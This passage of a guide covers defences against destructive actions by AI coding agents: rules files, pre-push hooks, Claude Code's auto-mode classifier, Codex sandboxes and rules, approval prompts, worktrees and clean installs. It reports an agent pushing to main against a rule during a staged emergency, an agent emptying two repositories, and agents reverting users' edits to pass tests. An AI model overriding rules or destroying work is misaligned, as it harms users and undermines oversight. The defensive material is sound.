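Many projects have a file of standing instructions for agents, such as `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code or `AGENTS.md` for Codex. Karakun's developer included a rule that if a push is rejected, the agent should stop, fetch, look at the remote branch and tell the user. Another rule requires the agent to read the output of `git diff --cached --stat` before every commit and account for each file listed, which would have exposed the mass deletion.

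The developer also tested whether the agent followed such rules. The agent pushed a routine change straight to `main` when it had no Git rules, but created a branch when a rule required pull requests. The developer then described an emergency in which production was down and the team was blocked, and the agent pushed its fix to `main` in 2 of 7 runs. Both fixes were correct and neither push needed force, but the rule didn't allow this exception. With only seven runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 71%.

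Next, the developer added a pre-push hook, a program that Git runs before each push and that can block it. This hook blocks an agent's pushes to `main` but allows the developer's. In six more emergency runs, the agent pushed its fix to a branch and waited for approval every time. The hook can also accept an override from the developer. The agent never used this override in 12 further runs, even when the user claimed to be on a flight and gave it full authority. Such a hook protects only one computer, whereas branch protection covers everyone who pushes.

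In tests of destructive actions, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview compares models with and without a cautionary system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model). Because the model is the same in both cases, this separates the effect of the wording from that of training. Karakun's emergency runs suggest it would be useful to repeat the comparison when the user is in a hurry.

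### Training a model to keep other people's edits

Training can change what an agent does before any instruction or rule applies. OpenAI again trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the agent for finishing the task without reverting them.

If someone edits a function that an agent has just rewritten, restoring the agent's version may be the quickest way to pass the tests. The extra reward during training encourages the agent to leave the edit in place and work around it. OpenAI also instructed Codex to ask the user about conflicting edits before going ahead, so better behavior in the product could come from the training, the instructions or both.

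The first model trained this way improved only slightly on OpenAI's avoidance test, and GPT-5.3-Codex still did badly when it had to undo its own work. The reward also does not discourage the use of npm's or pip's force flags.

### Claude Code's settings

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. The release note for version 2.1.183 on GitHub lists four commands that auto mode blocks when the user didn't ask to discard local work:

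- `git reset --hard`
- `git checkout -- .`
- `git clean -fd`
- `git stash drop`

The same version blocks `git commit --amend` if the agent didn't make the commit during that session.

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, in a later copy from November 2026, adds forced pushes, `git restore .` and `git stash clear` to the blocked commands. Since version 2.1.198, auto mode has also blocked most amendments to commits already on the server. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and shows the classifier whether there are staged, modified or untracked files. This automates part of the third step in the review procedure.

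An approval must be specific to lift the block. "You can force-push" isn't enough because it doesn't name a branch, and an approval normally covers one action. Anthropic's configuration guide says that "force-push this branch" authorizes a forced push, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. A user can also tell Claude not to push, which the classifier treats as a reason to block. But the classifier relies on rereading the conversation at each check, so the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

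An ordinary push to `main` needs no approval in auto mode. A team that wants a person to check pushes and resets can add this to its Claude Code settings:

```json
"permissions": {
  "ask": ["Bash(git push *)", "Bash(git reset *)"]
}
```

These rules match the beginning of a command. The npm and pip flags can appear anywhere in a command, so a hook that checks the whole command suits them better. Anthropic's published list doesn't name `--legacy-peer-deps` or `--break-system-packages`. It does include flags that disable a safety check, such as `--insecure`, and the classifier might apply that to pip's flag, but a team shouldn't count on it.

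Administrators who write their own list of blocked actions should include the entry `"$defaults"`. Without it, their list replaces Anthropic's, including the rule against forced pushes.

Auto mode was running when Claude emptied the two repositories in Karakun's account, and it approved each command because running a test, reverting a commit and pushing the result all looked normal. A classifier that checks for dangerous commands can miss one that looks harmless but has a disastrous result, so the test suite and branch protection still matter.

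### Codex's settings

Codex relies more on its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default sandbox on a user's computer blocks network access, which pushes and most package installs need, and makes the project's `.git` folder read-only. A hard reset has to write to that folder, so it shouldn't work without permission to leave the sandbox.

A change that iceweasel-oai described in *core* (2025) made Codex ask before any `git reset` that the user hadn't explicitly approved, whatever the sandbox or approval settings. Vaughan's *Destructive Command Defence in Depth* (2026) reports that version 0.144.5 extended the dangerous-command check to more forms of forced file deletion and gave clearer reasons for refusals.

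Users can write their own rules for commands that run outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Rules*, which describes the feature as experimental, gives three possible decisions: allow, prompt and forbidden. If several rules match, the strictest applies. This example follows OpenAI's format:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "push"],
    decision = "prompt",
    justification = "Check the branch for other people's commits.",
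)

prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "reset", "--hard"],
    decision = "forbidden",
    justification = "Commit the work to a temporary branch first.",
)
```

Codex may show the justification when it refuses a command. If the refusal suggests an alternative, the agent can try that instead of repeating the command. Git similarly suggests pulling after a rejected push.

These rules matter more now that OpenAI has retired `untrusted`, a stricter approval policy that required permission for destructive Git operations. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that under the remaining `on-request` policy, the agent requests permission only to leave its sandbox. Vaughan recommends that people who relied on the old policy add rules for `git commit` and `git push`.

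Codex can also send approval requests to a reviewing model, Auto-review, which OpenAI designed to block destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage. Auto-review sees relevant output from earlier commands, which could include Git's rejection message. Claude Code removes such output from the requests it sends to its own classifier so that hostile text in a file can't influence the decision, but this leaves the classifier with less context than Auto-review has.

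### Do people read approval prompts?

Frequent permission prompts slow people down, and many users stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

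Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

According to Anthropic's figures, having a person review every command in addition to auto mode would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6% (943 of 1,053), because the testers caught just 6 commands that auto mode had allowed.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. Someone with a day's uncommitted work in the directory might check a hard reset more carefully. The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But Anthropic didn't assign users to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

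Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They seem to consider plans more carefully because a plan gives them a real choice. It makes sense to prompt only for a few commands, such as pushes and hard resets, and to let routine ones run. At ten seconds each, 60 prompts a day take ten minutes, while five take less than one. A prompt that lists the commits a push would drop is much easier to judge than one showing only `git push --force`.

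### Keeping work out of the agent's reach

The easiest protection is to commit before handing over a task. OpenAI advises Codex users to work on a feature branch, start with a clean `git status` and commit often. A hard reset can then usually destroy only the work done since the last commit.

A separate worktree also keeps the developer's unfinished edits away from the agent:

```
git worktree add ../shop-agent -b agent-task
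```

Creating a Git worktree adds a second directory with its own branch, starting from the latest commit. A hard reset there doesn't change the files in the developer's directory. Separate worktrees would also have kept Cursor's subagents from overwriting each other's files. However, worktrees share one set of branches and stashes, and an agent can still force-push from any worktree.

Removing a worktree can also cause data loss. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.205* lists a fix for a Windows bug in which removing a worktree that contained a link to another folder could delete files outside the worktree. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists another fix in version 2.1.335, which Releasebot first detected in December. Before that fix, choosing "Remove" when Claude Code asked whether to remove a worktree could delete files or commits made while the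 question was open. Before removing a worktree, it helps to run `git status` in it and save any new commits elsewhere.

A disposable container offers more protection, because the team can rebuild its system Python and installed packages. It protects the project only if the agent works on a clone inside the container. If the container has access to the developer's own folder, a reset there changes the real files. If the container has push credentials, the agent can also overwrite a branch on the server.

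According to Aident AI's *How to Prevent Codex from Deleting Files*, OpenAI's investigation of accidental deletions in July 2026 found that the most common pattern involved full access without a sandbox. This is a second-hand account from a company blog, and it concerns file deletion rather than force flags, but it supports keeping the sandbox on.

### Installing without override flags on the build server

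For npm and pip, the build server is a good place to catch a force flag that worked on one computer. It should install from a clean copy of the project with the checks on:

```
npm ci --legacy-peer-deps=false

python3 -m venv .venv
.venv/bin/python -m pip install -r requirements.txt
```

The first command can make the build fail on a peer conflict that a saved setting was hiding. The other two lines install the Python packages in a virtual environment. No study has measured how many faults these commands prevent. Remote builds described in Expo's forum failed until someone added the flag. They show that a clean install can expose a conflict, and that a team under pressure may respond by switching the check off again.

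A search of the project's files makes that visible:

```
git grep -niE 'legacy.peer.deps|break.system.packages'
```

This search finds both flags in scripts, Dockerfiles and `.npmrc`, along with the matching environment variables. It excludes `--force`, which has too many legitimate uses to search for this way. Some results will be justified, such as pip's flag in a container image, and a comment beside the line can explain why. If nobody knows why a flag is there, the team can remove it on a branch and see whether the build still passes.
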